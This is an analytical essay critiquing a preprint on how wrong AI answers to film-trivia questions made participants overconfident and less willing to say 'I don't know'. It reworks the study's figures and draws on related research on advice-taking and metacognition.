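The paper reports confidence and accuracy separately. Subtracting one from the other gives a rough measure of how much people overrated their answers, provided that a rating of 70 means something like "I think there is a 70% chance that I'm right". For Study 2 without stakes, the calculation is:

- Baseline: 29.6 − 27.6 = 2 points
- AI condition: 75.9 − 10.0 = 66 points

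With stakes, the gaps are about 4 points without AI and 56 points with it. People without AI were right about as often as their average rating implied, while people with AI were far too confident.

The small gap in the baseline does not prove that these people were well calibrated, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose someone rates half her answers at 50 and gets all of them wrong, then rates the other half at 10 and gets 60% of them right. Her average confidence is 30 and her accuracy is 30%, so the gap is zero, even though she was more confident in the half she got entirely wrong. To check calibration, the researchers would have to group the answers by rating and see how many were right in each group.

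The 66-point gap in the AI condition is an average, in which any underrating offsets overrating. If some people with AI underrated their answers, others must have overrated theirs by more than 66 points. The average error, in either direction, was therefore at least 66 points, if the ratings are read as percentages.

The confidence averages are also hard to interpret. Everyone rated their confidence after every question, so the averages probably include questions that people declined. Someone who answered "I don't know" might choose 0 because she has no answer, or 100 because she is certain she doesn't know.

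This matters for the baseline, where people declined 17.3% of questions. If they rated all of those at 0, their average confidence in real answers was about 36, close to their 33% accuracy when answering. If they rated them all at 100, it was about 15, which would make them considerably underconfident. In the AI condition, people declined so rarely that their ratings of declined questions hardly affect the result. Their average confidence in real answers was 76 or 77 either way, and about 10% of those answers were right.

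Participants may also not have treated the scale as a probability. The question was "How confident are you about your answer?", and someone might choose 76 to mean "fairly sure" without expecting to be right three times in four. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain. But both groups used the same scale, and the group that was right much less often gave much higher ratings. Whether people felt they now knew the answer or simply trusted the AI is a separate question.

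### What the answers would have cost

The payment rule of ten cents an answer gives another way to measure the harm, because it puts the same price on every mistake. The paper does not report average earnings, but the accuracy and suspension rates imply them:

average earnings over six questions = 60 cents × (share correct − share wrong)

In the baseline with stakes, people got 33.4% of questions right and 45.5% wrong, so they lost about 7 cents on average. People with AI got 17.3% right and 80.9% wrong, and lost about 38 cents. Someone who declined every question would have lost nothing. The loss figures assume that the researchers applied the rule in full and did not stop anyone's total from falling below zero.

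The losses were similar in the other two experiments. People without AI lost about 3 cents in Study 3 and 4 cents in Study 4, while people with AI lost about 36 and 39 cents.

People with AI in Study 2 probably didn't expect to lose money. Their average confidence was 73.5, and if they had been right that often, they would have earned about 28 cents by answering all six questions. Answering was reasonable given that confidence, and the mistake that lost them money was believing the answers.

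The people without AI also lost money. To break even, participants with money at stake needed to get 50% of the questions they answered right, but the most accurate group got about 45%. On average, participants in each of these groups would have earned more by typing "I don't know" for all six questions.

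## Did people weigh the AI's answer or hand over the judgment?

Capraro reportedly said that participants' behaviour "looked less like integrating a second opinion and more like outsourcing the judgment altogether". Marcoccia and colleagues express the same idea in different words in the preprint, writing that people usually give advice too little weight but that their participants "did the opposite". They also use the philosopher Roberto Casati's distinction between a tool that takes over a mental task and one that supports a person who keeps doing it. A calculator takes over long division, for example, while a spelling checker that underlines a word leaves the writer to decide whether it is wrong.

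According to the remark, people mostly adopted the AI's answer and did so without weighing it against anything of their own. The published figures support the claim that people mostly adopted the answer quite well. The claim that they didn't weigh it is harder to support, because someone who weighs an answer carefully may also end up adopting it.

### How people usually treat a second opinion

In the standard advice experiment, people typically move about a third of the way towards the adviser's estimate. If a woman thinks a jar holds 60 coins and her adviser says 90, she would settle on about 70.

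Moving a third of the way is too little even if the adviser is only as accurate as she is. If each of them is typically off by 12 coins (the standard deviation of their errors) and their errors are unrelated, the midpoint of their estimates will be off by about 8.5 coins. Moving only a third of the way leaves her off by about 8.9, which is slightly worse. The loss is larger when the adviser is better than she is. If the adviser is typically off by only 6 coins, she should move 80% of the way, which would cut her error to about 5.4 coins. Moving a third of the way cuts it only to about 8.2.

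Joshua Zonca and three colleagues found much the same in a 2026 study in *Communications Psychology*. In two experiments, 89 people dealt with seven artificial advisers. Some advisers were better than the participant and some were worse, some were overconfident and some cautious, and one had roughly the participant's own characteristics. The participants' egocentric bias persisted even when the researchers had told them how good they and the adviser were. Their performance fell furthest short of the best possible when they had the best advisers.

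Those advisers were artificial too, so people don't automatically hand their judgment to a machine. But Zonca's participants had their own judgments, which they overvalued, and they could learn something about each adviser. Many participants in the film experiments had no judgment of their own and couldn't learn about the adviser.

### Why the usual measure doesn't work here

We can't calculate a weight on advice for the film experiments because participants didn't give an answer before seeing the AI's. In Studies 1a to 3, the option to ask the AI appeared with the question, and in Study 4, the AI's answer appeared with it. A participant who typed "falcon" may have first thought of "cat" or had no answer in mind.

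Collecting first answers would have helped, but the formula would still not apply, because answers such as "cat" and "falcon" are not points on a numerical scale. With questions like these, researchers can count how often people switch to the adviser's answer when it differs from their own. That rate is hard to compare with the usual average weight of one third, which can mean either that everybody moved a third of the way toward the adviser's number or that a third of people adopted it and the rest ignored it.

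Weight on advice can also be measured only if a person starts with an opinion. In the Study 3 baseline without stakes, participants declined to answer nearly a third of the questions, and many of the answers they gave were probably guesses. Someone who has never seen *Joseph: King of Dreams* has no opinion about the pet to weigh against the AI's. In the standard experiment, people have already committed to a number when they see the advice, which may make them reluctant to abandon it. So the film experiments might have found more deference than the older research even if the adviser had been a person.

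### How much copying the scores imply

The baseline groups can stand in, roughly, for the missing first answers. Chance decided who got the AI, so the baseline shows how often people in the AI condition would have been right on their own. Marcoccia and colleagues do not make the following calculation, but their figures allow it:

share copied = (baseline accuracy − accuracy with AI) ÷ (baseline accuracy − accuracy of pure copying)

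This measure has the same form as weight on advice. It is 0 if the group with AI scored the same as the baseline, and 1 if the group scored what a person would score by copying the AI every time.

People who always copied the AI would have scored 5.6% on average if the coders accepted only the green turtle among the stored answers, and 11.1% if they also accepted the white football shirts with blue trim. The table uses the lower score, so the calculation for Study 2 without stakes is (27.6 − 10.0) ÷ (27.6 − 5.6), or 80%.

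| Study | Stakes | Questions on which people saw the AI's answer | Estimated share of questions on which they copied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 91% | 80% |
| 3 | No | 88% | 78% |
| 4 | No | 100% | 92% |
| 2 | Yes | 82% | 58% |
| 3 | Yes | 75% | 51% |
| 4 | Yes | 100% | 59% |

People seem to have copied about nine in ten of the AI answers they saw when there were no stakes, and six or seven in ten when there were. The Next Web reports a similar figure for Shaw and Nave's experiments, where people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time.

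These estimates are rough. Using the higher score for pure copying would put the share for Study 4 without stakes at an impossible 124%, so the coders probably rejected most of the answers that mentioned blue trim. The calculation also assumes that people who didn't copy were right as often as the baseline. If they mostly kept answers they were sure of, they were right more often than that, and the share copied must have been higher to bring the average down so far. For example, if people were right half the time when they kept their own answer, the share copied in Study 4 with stakes would be 80% instead of 59%.

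Loose copying would also make the table's figures too low. One stored answer describes "a small, older-model Fiat 500", and a participant who shortened it to "an old car" would have scored a point. But seeing a named car may have led some people to name a different one instead of typing "a car". They would have lost the point without copying anything, which would make the figures too high.

Marcoccia and colleagues have posted their data, so anyone could check this more directly by counting the typed replies that match one of the stored answers and subtracting the matches that occur by chance in the baseline.

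### The right answers that disappeared

As simpler support for their view, Marcoccia and colleagues note that people with AI advice and no stakes answered more questions than the baseline but got fewer right. The advice must therefore have turned some answers that would have been correct into errors. If it had only given people something to type where they would have declined to answer, the number of correct answers would not have fallen.

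Their published averages also give a minimum for how many correct answers were lost. In Study 3 without stakes, accuracy was 27.8% in the baseline and 10.5% with AI. Even if people with AI had reached all their correct answers by themselves, they would have lost 17.3 of the 27.8 points, or 62%. Some of them surely copied the green turtle, so the true loss was larger. The minimum was 64% in Study 2 and 73% in Study 4. With stakes, it was between 41% and 48%.

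This is better evidence for Capraro's reading than the fall in "I don't know", because it concerns people who would have answered correctly without the AI. At least three in five of those correct answers disappeared once people could see the AI's answer, whereas a typical adviser moves people only a third of the way toward the advice.

But some of the right answers people gave up must have been guesses, although Marcoccia and colleagues write that people abandoned answers "they knew, or could have reached". A participant might plan to type "green" because most turtles are green, until the AI tells her that this one is yellow with black patterns. Her guess happens to be acceptable, but she has no reason to prefer it to a specific claim from a source she trusts. A participant who remembers the cat in *Joseph: King of Dreams* and types "falcon" anyway gives up much more. Both would lose a point,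 and the published figures don't distinguish between them.

The same problem affects another argument in the study. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro note that advice contradicting a person's tentative belief normally lowers her confidence and should make her more inclined to decline to answer. In their experiments wrong advice did the reverse, "as though the fluent response resolved deliberation prematurely". This would be surprising among people who had a tentative belief. But the averages also include people who had no idea, and the advice contradicted nothing they believed, so their confidence would naturally rise when they were given an answer.

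### Money brought some judgment back

In Studies 2 and 3, people with access to AI scored higher when a few cents a question were at stake, which suggests they had not handed over their judgment altogether. But they also asked for advice less often, so they may have overruled little of the advice they saw.

Study 4 rules out that explanation because the AI's answer was always on the screen. Accuracy still doubled with stakes, from 7.2% to 14.3%. Out of six questions, the average person gave about 4.7 wrong answers with stakes and 5.5 without. A little over half of that difference came from extra correct answers and the rest from extra "I don't know" replies. Some people must have read the AI's answer and rejected it.

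People with AI more likely went back to answers they would have given without it than looked the answers up. People without AI had the same reason to search and at least as much to gain from it, yet stakes did not raise their accuracy in Study 4 at all. Seeing a dubious AI answer might also prompt a search, though, and that would happen only in the AI condition. Others may have given vaguer answers to be safe, such as "a car" for Monica's vehicle. That can't explain much of the improvement, because 43% of the group would have had to switch from a wrong answer to "a car" to produce all of it on that one question.

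Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's "willingness, not capacity" to use their own judgment. Study 4 supports their claim about capacity, and it shows that "altogether" is too strong a word for what participants did. But participants in the AI condition were still 20 points less accurate than the baseline with no money at stake and 13 points less accurate with it, so the money recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy.

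### Was it unreasonable to follow the AI?

People who adopt an answer outright may have weighed it first. A person who trusts herself and her adviser equally can settle halfway between their answers if they are numbers, but if they are animals she has to choose one, and it makes sense to choose the one most likely to be right.

Suppose Carla is 40% sure that Asenath's pet is a cat and thinks that ten other animals, including a falcon, are equally likely at 6% each. She also believes that the AI is right 75% of the time, and that when it is wrong it could equally well name any of the other ten animals on her list. The AI says "falcon". If the pet really is a falcon, the chance of that reply is 75%. If it is anything else, the chance is 2.5%. Carla should multiply each animal's starting probability by the chance of the reply:

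- Falcon: 0.06 × 0.75 = 0.045
- Cat: 0.40 × 0.025 = 0.010
- The other nine animals together: 0.54 × 0.025 = 0.0135

The falcon's share of the total is about 66% and the cat's is about 15%, so Carla should type "falcon". She reaches that answer by weighing all the information she had. If she had started out 80% sure of the cat, the same calculation would put the cat at about 51% and the falcon at 38%, so she should have kept her answer.

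So careful weighing and outsourcing lead to the same reply when a person starts with only a weak idea. The replies differ when she is sure enough of "cat" to keep it after weighing the advice, because someone who has handed over the judgment will type "falcon" regardless. In Study 2, people without AI or stakes gave an average confidence rating of only 30, so most participants were probably in Carla's position. To tell weighing from outsourcing, researchers would need to know how sure each person was before seeing the advice.

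Carla's 75% is invented, but someone who believed it would have been right to answer even with money at stake, because she would expect to gain five cents a question. Participants had little reason to believe anything much lower. Marcoccia and colleagues describe no feedback in their procedure, so a participant who had copied five wrong answers had no more reason to doubt the sixth. If she judged the AI by the chatbots she used at home, she had some reason to expect correct answers, since the leading models that the researchers tested were often right on every question except the one about Monica's car.

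The wording of the stored answers offered some clues, but mainly to people who knew the films. One answer gives Agatha in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* a pentagram-shaped birthmark on her neck, but in the film the birthmark is on her face and shaped like Mexico. A viewer who remembered it had good reason to doubt the rest of the answer. Other answers surround the error with true details. One correctly names the team in *Bend It Like Beckham* as the Hounslow Harriers before giving it a yellow kit, and another correctly credits Michael Ende with the novel behind *Momo* before calling the turtle grey. A participant who recognised one of those true details would have trusted the answer more.

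Zonca, quoted by the University of Milano-Bicocca, compares judging advisers to asking two acquaintances how to invest some savings, one a show-off who is always sure of himself and the other cautious but often right. A sensible investor considers how competent each of them is and how far to trust their confidence. Participants in the film experiments got advice only from an AI that sounded certain, like the show-off, and they had no record of its past advice.

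Shaw and Nave's experiments used puzzles that people can work out, so participants had a better chance of catching the AI's mistakes than in the film experiments, where reasoning can't reveal details such as the colour of a football kit. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, accuracy fell to about 31% when the AI was wrong. People who generally trusted technology followed wrong answers more often, while those who enjoy thinking hard, or are good at solving unfamiliar problems, rejected them more often. These results support the claim that people handed over their judgment better than the film experiments do, because participants who copied a wrong solution had usually passed up the chance to check it.

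### What the wrong advice isolates

Marcoccia and colleagues have a good reply to part of this, because they made the advice wrong to isolate deference. Their participants learned almost nothing true about the films from the AI, yet they nearly stopped saying "I don't know". A plausible-looking answer is therefore enough to produce the effect, even when it's wrong.

Experimenters can't tell whether participants were careless to defer to the AI just by giving them wrong advice. They would also have to ask participants how reliable they thought the AI was, or show them that it had been wrong before and see whether they still relied on it.

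Researchers can measure such beliefs. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes two experiments in which 500 people planned events. Some could ask an AI for advice, and others were randomly assigned to receive it or not. The researchers examined how people's confidence in themselves and in the AI each contributed to their use of advice. The film experiments recorded only participants' confidence in their final answers, and only in Study 2. If participants had also said how often they expected the AI to be right, researchers could distinguish people who copied it because they thought it reliable from people who copied it without caring whether it was right.

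### Would any confident answer have done?

Every comparison in the preprint is between an AI's answer and no answer, although its title attributes the effect to AI advice. No group saw the same words from a human adviser or an unnamed source. People might have typed "falcon" just as readily if the screen had said the answer came from a previous participant.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro propose that having a fluent answer available lowers the threshold for answering, whatever the subject. A person can also give a fluent answer, so human advice would likely reduce "I don't know" responses too. If it reduced them just as much, the result would still matter, because chatbots supply fluent answers more easily and more often than people do. But it would then be a finding about advice in general, and the paper's title would be too narrow.

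Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, included the groups that the film experiments lack. Participants decided how to make a donation after discussing it with an AI chatbot or another person, or without any advice. They judged the AI advisers to be more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree. Yet their decisions did not differ across the three groups. Evidently, people can rate an AI as the better adviser without following its advice more than they would a person's.

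That result doesn't transfer directly to film trivia, because a donor already has values and preferences to decide by, and no answer key marks her choice wrong. She starts out like the person in the example above who is 80% sure of the cat. The AI in Cheung also shared more facts and gave its opinion more often than the human advisers did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing that an adviser is an AI. Researchers could easily isolate that effect for the film questions by showing everyone the same stored answers and telling some people that the answers came from an AI, some that they came from another participant, and the rest nothing about the source. Cutting the answers down to a single word for half of each group would show how much the fluent wording matters.

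### Thirty pence for six questions

Participants may also have copied the AI because they wanted to finish. To earn £6 an hour from the £0.30 base fee, someone would have to finish in three minutes, or half a minute per question including the time to read the instructions. They would have little reason to spend that time trying to remember a film from years ago when an answer was already on the screen.

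Laziness doesn't explain everything. In Studies 1b to 3, the quickest option was to type "idk", while getting an AI answer took an extra click and some reading. People who had AI and no stakes still asked for it on about nine questions in ten. They may have been curious or wanted to give a proper answer. They may also have assumed that researchers who put an AI button beside every question wanted them to press it. Someone who presses the button for that reason and then types the AI's answer is cooperating with the researchers, and may not believe the answer at all.

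Low effort would explain the effect of stakes fairly well. Participants could earn 60 cents, more than the base fee, for getting all six questions right, so they had a reason to pause over an answer. They asked the AI less often and overruled it more often. But the same pattern would appear if they had trusted the AI from the start and looked at its answers more critically once money was at stake. Response times would help to separate the two explanations, but the preprint doesn't report any. If people who copied the AI typically did so within a few seconds, they would hardly have had time to compare its answer with their own memory. Those who took as long as people in the baseline may well have tried to remember the film, failed, and accepted the only answer they had.

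## Did AI lower the bar for answering, or make people feel they knew?

People may have said "I don't know" less often because they felt more confident, or because they needed less confidence to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people have a lower threshold for deciding that they "know enough to respond" when a fluent answer is available, which they call one interpretation consistent with their data. The remedy depends on the cause, since people who overrate the AI's answer need better information about the AI, while those who have stopped minding mistakes need a reason to care about them.

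### When a doubtful answer is worth giving

In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, a person estimates the probability p that her best answer is right, and gives that answer if p is above her threshold for answering. If nothing plausible comes to mind, her best answer is a wild guess and p is zero.

Where the threshold should be depends on what she stands to gain and lose. Suppose a right answer earns her G, a wrong one costs her L, and declining earns nothing. On average, answering brings her

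p × G − (1 − p) × L

which is more than zero when

p > L ÷ (G + L)

This gives a break-even point of 0.5 for the film experiments, where G and L were both ten cents. If a wrong answer had cost a dollar, the break-even point would have been 100 ÷ 110, or about 0.91.

Koriat and Goldsmith tested the model on 71 students at the University of Haifa, using 60 general-knowledge questions such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. The students first had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and say how likely each answer was to be right. They then took the same test for money and could leave questions blank. A right answer earned one shekel. A wrong answer cost some students one shekel and others ten, so the break-even probability of being right was 0.5 for the first group and 0.91 for the second.

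To estimate each student's threshold, the researchers tried every confidence level the student had used and kept the one that best separated the answers given from those withheld. One threshold per student fitted 92% of their decisions. Among students who wrote their own answers, as the film participants did, the average threshold was 0.50 when a mistake cost one shekel and 0.80 when it cost ten. Larger penalties therefore made students more cautious, but by less than the formula recommends.

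Without money at stake, G and L are both zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero and money sets no threshold. People who decline to answer must then do so from honesty, habit or a dislike of being wrong. The formula can still account for these motives if G and L include the gains and losses people feel. Suppose someone feels a gain of 7 from being right and a loss of 3 from being wrong, in arbitrary units. Her threshold is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3. One way AI could lower it is by giving her something else to blame for a mistake. Her loss from being wrong may then be only 1, which would reduce her threshold to 1 ÷ 8, or about 0.13.

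### Higher confidence or a lower threshold?

AI could also reduce "I don't know" replies without changing the threshold. Suppose a participant answers whenever she thinks she has at least a 40% chance of being right. On her own, she gives her best guess a 30% chance and declines to answer. Then she reads the AI's reply, gives it a 75% chance, and submits it. Average confidence in Study 2 rose by about this much in the condition without stakes, from 30 to 76.

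By a rough calculation, such a rise in confidence could account for nearly all of the fall in suspension in Study 2. The calculation treats confidence in each group as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 27 points, which is about how much participants' average ratings varied within groups. In the baseline with stakes, average confidence was 37.7 and people declined 21.1% of questions, about the rate expected if they declined whenever their confidence was below 16. With AI and stakes, average confidence was 73.5. If the threshold had stayed at 16, people would have declined about 1.7% of questions, and they actually declined 1.8%.

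The match is this close partly by luck. Ratings of single answers vary more than people's averages do, and with a standard deviation of 35 the same calculation gives 3.4%. Real ratings also can't follow a bell curve exactly, because the scale stops at 0 and 100. But the calculation shows that Study 2's results can be explained without a lower threshold for answering.

Average confidence was 46 points higher with AI when there were no stakes and 36 points higher when there were. A lower threshold for answering would not have raised it by itself. People would have given answers they had previously withheld, and since those were the answers they trusted least, their average confidence in the answers they gave would have fallen, while their average over all six questions would have stayed the same. So if the ratings reflect how sure people were when they decided to answer, AI must have raised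 their confidence, whether or not it also lowered their threshold.

The threshold also had little room to fall. People in the baseline with stakes answered 79% of the questions, although their average confidence was 38. Even if they had rated every declined question at zero, their average confidence in the answers they gave would have been about 48, below the break-even point of 50. The students in Haifa, who faced the same one-for-one payments, were more cautious. Perhaps ten cents was too little to worry about, or the film participants didn't treat the confidence scale as a probability.

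However, the order of events in Study 2 makes it hard to rule out the authors' interpretation. The film participants rated their confidence after each response, whereas the students in Haifa rated their answers before they could decline. Someone might type "falcon" despite serious doubts because she no longer minds being wrong, and rate her confidence at 70 only after she has committed to the answer.

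Some evidence suggests that making a choice can affect the confidence ratings that follow it. Clara Colombatto, Sean Rintel and Lev Tankelevitch report in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* that people who chose to decline AI advice became more confident in their own planning afterwards, while people randomly assigned to get no advice did not. The researchers suggest that those who declined may have been justifying their decision. If people who copy an AI's answer do the same, they could be giving high ratings because they answered, rather than answering because they felt confident. Study 2's averages are therefore consistent with both explanations.

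### Comparing people who are equally confident

Comparing how often people decline to answer at the same level of confidence, with and without AI, would separate the two accounts. For example, if people in both conditions declined a quarter of the questions on which they rated their confidence between 20 and 40, AI did not change the threshold for answering and reduced suspension by raising people's confidence. If people without AI declined a quarter of those questions and people with AI declined hardly any, AI lowered the threshold.

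Marcoccia and colleagues do not report this comparison, but they collected a confidence rating after every question in Study 2 and have posted their data. Anyone could make it if the posted file keeps the ratings for each question rather than only each person's average. The result would be suggestive at best, because people with AI in Study 2 declined to answer only about 40 of roughly 2,500 questions, which would leave few cases at each level of confidence.

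The ratings of declined questions are a more serious problem. The comparison depends on how confident people were in the answers they withheld, but a rating given after "I don't know" may not measure that. Some people may also have skipped the rating because they had no answer to rate. The statistical tables show no confidence score for 13 of the 812 participants, all of them in the baseline, where people declined far more often. If other participants skipped the rating only when they declined, the data lack the ratings needed for the comparison.

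Koriat and Goldsmith's procedure avoids this difficulty because everyone gives a best answer and rates their confidence in it before deciding whether to withhold it. Researchers could use the same procedure with the film questions, showing some people the AI's reply in both rounds. They would then have a confidence rating for every withheld answer and could estimate how confident each person must be to give an answer.

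Researchers would have to check whether asking for confidence ratings changes the threshold. In Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment, half the students answered every question and rated their confidence before taking a version that let them decline to answer. The other half took the two versions in the reverse order. The average threshold was 0.75 for students who gave ratings first and 0.56 for the others, although the difference was clear only on one type of question. In Study 2 of the film experiments, by contrast, asking for ratings may have encouraged guessing.

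The same experiment also provides a precedent for explaining the film results by confidence alone. Koriat and Goldsmith gave 30 students a mixture of ordinary questions and "deceptive" ones, which tend to bring a wrong answer to mind. Asked for the capital of Australia, for instance, many people confidently say Sydney instead of Canberra. The students' average confidence was almost the same on both types, but they were right far less often on the deceptive questions:

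| Questions | Average confidence | Correct when students had to answer | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31% | 28% | 0.68 |
| Deceptive | 32% | 12% | 0.63 |

The students applied much the same threshold to both types of question, with no more difference than chance could explain. But on the deceptive questions, their confidence was almost unrelated to whether their answers were right. They still relied on it, presumably because they had no better guide.

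Without AI or stakes, the film participants had an average confidence of 30 and got 28% of answers correct, much like these students on ordinary questions. The AI's replies may have made the film questions deceptive by supplying a "Sydney" for each one. But the effect on confidence was much stronger. People who could see the AI's answers had an average confidence of 76, compared with only 32 for the Haifa students on deceptive questions.

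### Trust, cost and fluency

Marcoccia and colleagues leave open three possible mechanisms. People may trust the AI, having an answer available may make it feel easier to commit to one, or the AI's fluency may stop people from feeling the doubt that would normally make them pause. In the model, trust raises p, and feeling that it is easier to commit lowers the threshold. Fluency could raise p, or it could stop people from comparing p with the threshold at all.

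| Mechanism | Effect on confidence | "I don't know" at equal confidence | What should bring it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI | Rises with the AI's perceived reliability | As common as without AI | Evidence that the AI is often wrong |
| Lower felt cost of committing | Need not change | Rarer than without AI | Making people answer for their mistakes |
| Fluency cutting off doubt | Rises most after smooth, detailed replies | As common as without AI, or rarer if people never consider declining | Halting or hedged wording, or a prompt to pause |

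Study 2 gives some reason to doubt that AI worked mainly by making mistakes seem less serious, because that doesn't explain why confidence rose so much. The effect of financial stakes in Studies 3 and 4 is less informative. Money raised the rate at which people with AI declined to answer by about 6 points, as one would expect if mistakes had seemed minor without it. But people who only half trusted the AI would also decline more often once the payment rule raised the level of confidence they needed to answer.

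Colombatto and colleagues offer evidence that trust affects how people use AI advice. In their first experiment, 200 people planned events such as a camping trip and could request a plan from an AI, which they did 81% of the time. People requested advice more often if they were more confident in the AI beforehand, and less often if they were more confident in themselves. Among those who requested advice, people with more confidence in the AI submitted plans closer to its text. These are correlations, so they don't prove that trust caused the copying. People who use AI frequently might both trust it more and have a habit of copying from it.

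Research reviewed in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) supports the fluency mechanism. The review describes a pattern called metacognitive laziness. A task that feels difficult normally prompts people to check how well they are doing. Instant, fluent AI answers remove much of that difficulty, so people, especially novices, accept the output instead of verifying it. But the review focuses on negative effects, so it isn't a good guide to how often fluent answers have no such effect.

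The film experiments contain an unplanned test of fluency. Participants saw stored replies chosen at random, some fuller than others. One reply about the turtle in *Momo* describes it only as yellow with black patterns. Another calls it grey, adds that people often refer to it as "the Grey Turtle", and mentions the novel behind the film. If detail and polish make people more confident, those who saw the fuller reply should have given higher ratings in Study 2. Six questions with three replies each would be too few to separate the effect of polish from that of plausibility, since a grey turtle is more believable than a yellow one. Still, trust in the AI alone would be unlikely to explain a large difference in confidence between replies from the same AI.

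### Where epistemia fits

Marcoccia and colleagues interpret their results through epistemia, the tendency to accept AI output because it sounds plausible. Epistemia concerns how people arrive at p. For example, a person might read that Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams* is a falcon, which "appears with her in several scenes". She has only a sentence that sounds as if its writer had watched the film, whereas someone who remembers seeing a cat in it has evidence about the pet. If she raises p because of how the sentence reads, she is showing epistemia.

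On this account, people are too confident in the AI's answer, and their threshold for answering may not have changed. Yet Marcoccia and colleagues link epistemia directly to a lower threshold, which they say may reduce suspension of judgment and inflate confidence. In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, people decide whether to answer by comparing their confidence with the threshold, so lowering the threshold cannot inflate their confidence.

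The abstract's suggestion that AI may "alter the metacognitive threshold" could mean two things. "Threshold" usually means how confident someone must be before she answers. If AI lowers that threshold, people with AI should decline to answer less often than equally confident people without it. But the word may be used more loosely, for how much evidence someone needs before she feels that she knows. The suggestion makes sense on this reading, because a fluent sentence is weak evidence and people with AI may treat it as enough. AI would then change how confident people feel, and people with and without it should decline equally often when they are equally confident.

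Epistemia also differs from ordinary trust, although both lead people to copy the AI. Someone who believes a chatbot because it has usually been right is persuaded by its record rather than the polish of its reply, even if this particular answer is wrong. To demonstrate epistemia, researchers would have to vary how plausible the wording sounds while keeping people's beliefs about the AI's reliability the same. In the experiments, people accepted wrong answers, which either epistemia or trust could explain.

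### Whose knowledge did people rate?

A participant who typed "falcon" and rated her confidence at 76 may have felt that she now knew what pet Asenath had, or she may have meant that the AI was probably right. The question asked about "your answer", which fits both readings, so the ratings don't distinguish between them. The difference hardly matters for her decision to answer, since she would earn ten cents for a correct answer whether it came from her memory or the AI. But if she was only rating the AI, the study doesn't show that AI made her feel more knowledgeable.

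People sometimes mistake information they have looked up for their own knowledge. PsyPost's *people attribute information they found online to their own memory* describes an experiment in which people answered 50 general-knowledge questions from memory, with Google or with Wikipedia. They later saw the same questions mixed with 20 new ones, and said whether they had used their own knowledge or the internet for each. Google users were less accurate about this than Wikipedia users. One explanation is that Google supplies an answer almost as quickly as memory does, while searching through a Wikipedia article reminds people that the knowledge came from somewhere else. A chatbot's two-sentence reply is more like the Google result. However, the film participants gave their ratings moments after reading the reply, so few can have forgotten where it came from.

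Marcoccia and colleagues compare their result with experiments by Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), who asked people to explain things such as how tornadoes form. People who had searched the internet for explanations then rated their knowledge of unrelated questions more highly than people who had not. Because they had not looked up those questions, their ratings more clearly reflected what they believed they knew themselves. The film experiments included no such measure. To copy the design, researchers would take the AI away after six questions and ask participants how well they expected to do on another six alone.

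Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* that Fisher, Goddu and Keil did not measure how well people could answer. Higher ratings alone don't prove that people overestimated themselves, so Mattes and Pieschl had 166 people write explanations with and without the internet. Participants rated their confidence in each explanation from 1 to 7, and independent raters scored the explanations from 0 to 7. After writing, people's confidence exceeded their score by an average of 0.55 points with the internet and 0.25 without it. This supports the earlier conclusion only weakly, because the difference was statistically significant on a one-sided test but would not have been on the usual two-sided one.

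Telling participants how the raters would score their explanations made their confidence more accurate. So part of the overestimation may have come from people judging themselves by an easier standard than the raters used. A similar mismatch could affect the film ratings if someone who typed "Fiat" felt sure that she had the right sort of car.

Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found across four experiments that people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain more highly than people who read the same explanations without searching. If AI advice worked the same way, people who asked for the AI's answer would feel more knowledgeable than people who simply saw it on the screen. Across Studies 3 and 4, "I don't know" replies were about equally rare whether people asked for the answer or were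 simply shown it. But neither study measured confidence, so asking may have affected how knowledgeable people felt without affecting how often they answered.

### Confidence in oneself and in the AI

The second experiment by Colombatto and colleagues comes closest to showing what the film ratings meant, because people rated themselves and the AI separately. Three hundred people planned four events and gave both ratings, from 1 to 7, before and after planning each one. The researchers randomly chose 146 people to see an AI's plan for the second and third events, while the other 154 planned everything alone.

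Seeing the AI's plan raised people's confidence in the AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest but clear effect. It did not raise their average confidence in themselves. Colombatto and colleagues nevertheless conclude that advice boosts self-confidence, because people's ratings after the task depended less on their earlier ratings if they had seen advice. This means advice raised the self-confidence of people who started out unsure and lowered that of people who started out sure, by similar amounts. That is better evidence that advice narrowed the differences in people's self-confidence than that it raised self-confidence overall.

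No effect lasted until the fourth event, which everyone planned without help. By then, people who had seen the AI's plans were no more confident in themselves than people who had not. This differs from what Fisher, Goddu and Keil found with internet searches, but two pieces of advice may have been too few to change how people saw their own abilities.

If film participants reacted the same way, most of their extra confidence was confidence in the AI. But planning a dinner party is different from naming a cartoon pet. Most people have some idea of how good they are at planning, and two pages of suggestions won't change it much. Someone who has never seen *Joseph: King of Dreams* has no basis for confidence in their own answer, and in the planning experiment, advice raised self-confidence most among people who started with the least.

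Colombatto and colleagues also removed three important steps from each AI plan without telling anyone. People who saw the plans included 18% of the missing steps in their own, compared with 25% for people who worked alone. Their plans were more complete overall because the AI supplied many other steps, but they were less likely to think of the ones that had been removed. A detailed plan may look finished, just as a fluent answer may look right, so people have little reason to consult their own knowledge.

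### Overconfidence when the AI helps

In the film experiments, almost any confidence in the AI's answers was unwarranted. By contrast, Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports on research with problems where ChatGPT usually helped. Participants solved logical reasoning problems from the American Law School Admission Test and estimated how well they had done. The researchers promised extra pay for accurate estimates, so participants had a reason to think about them.

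*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports results from two experiments, with 246 and 452 participants. In the smaller one, people with AI scored about 3 points above a comparison baseline but overestimated their scores by about 4 points on average, which was more than the AI had added.

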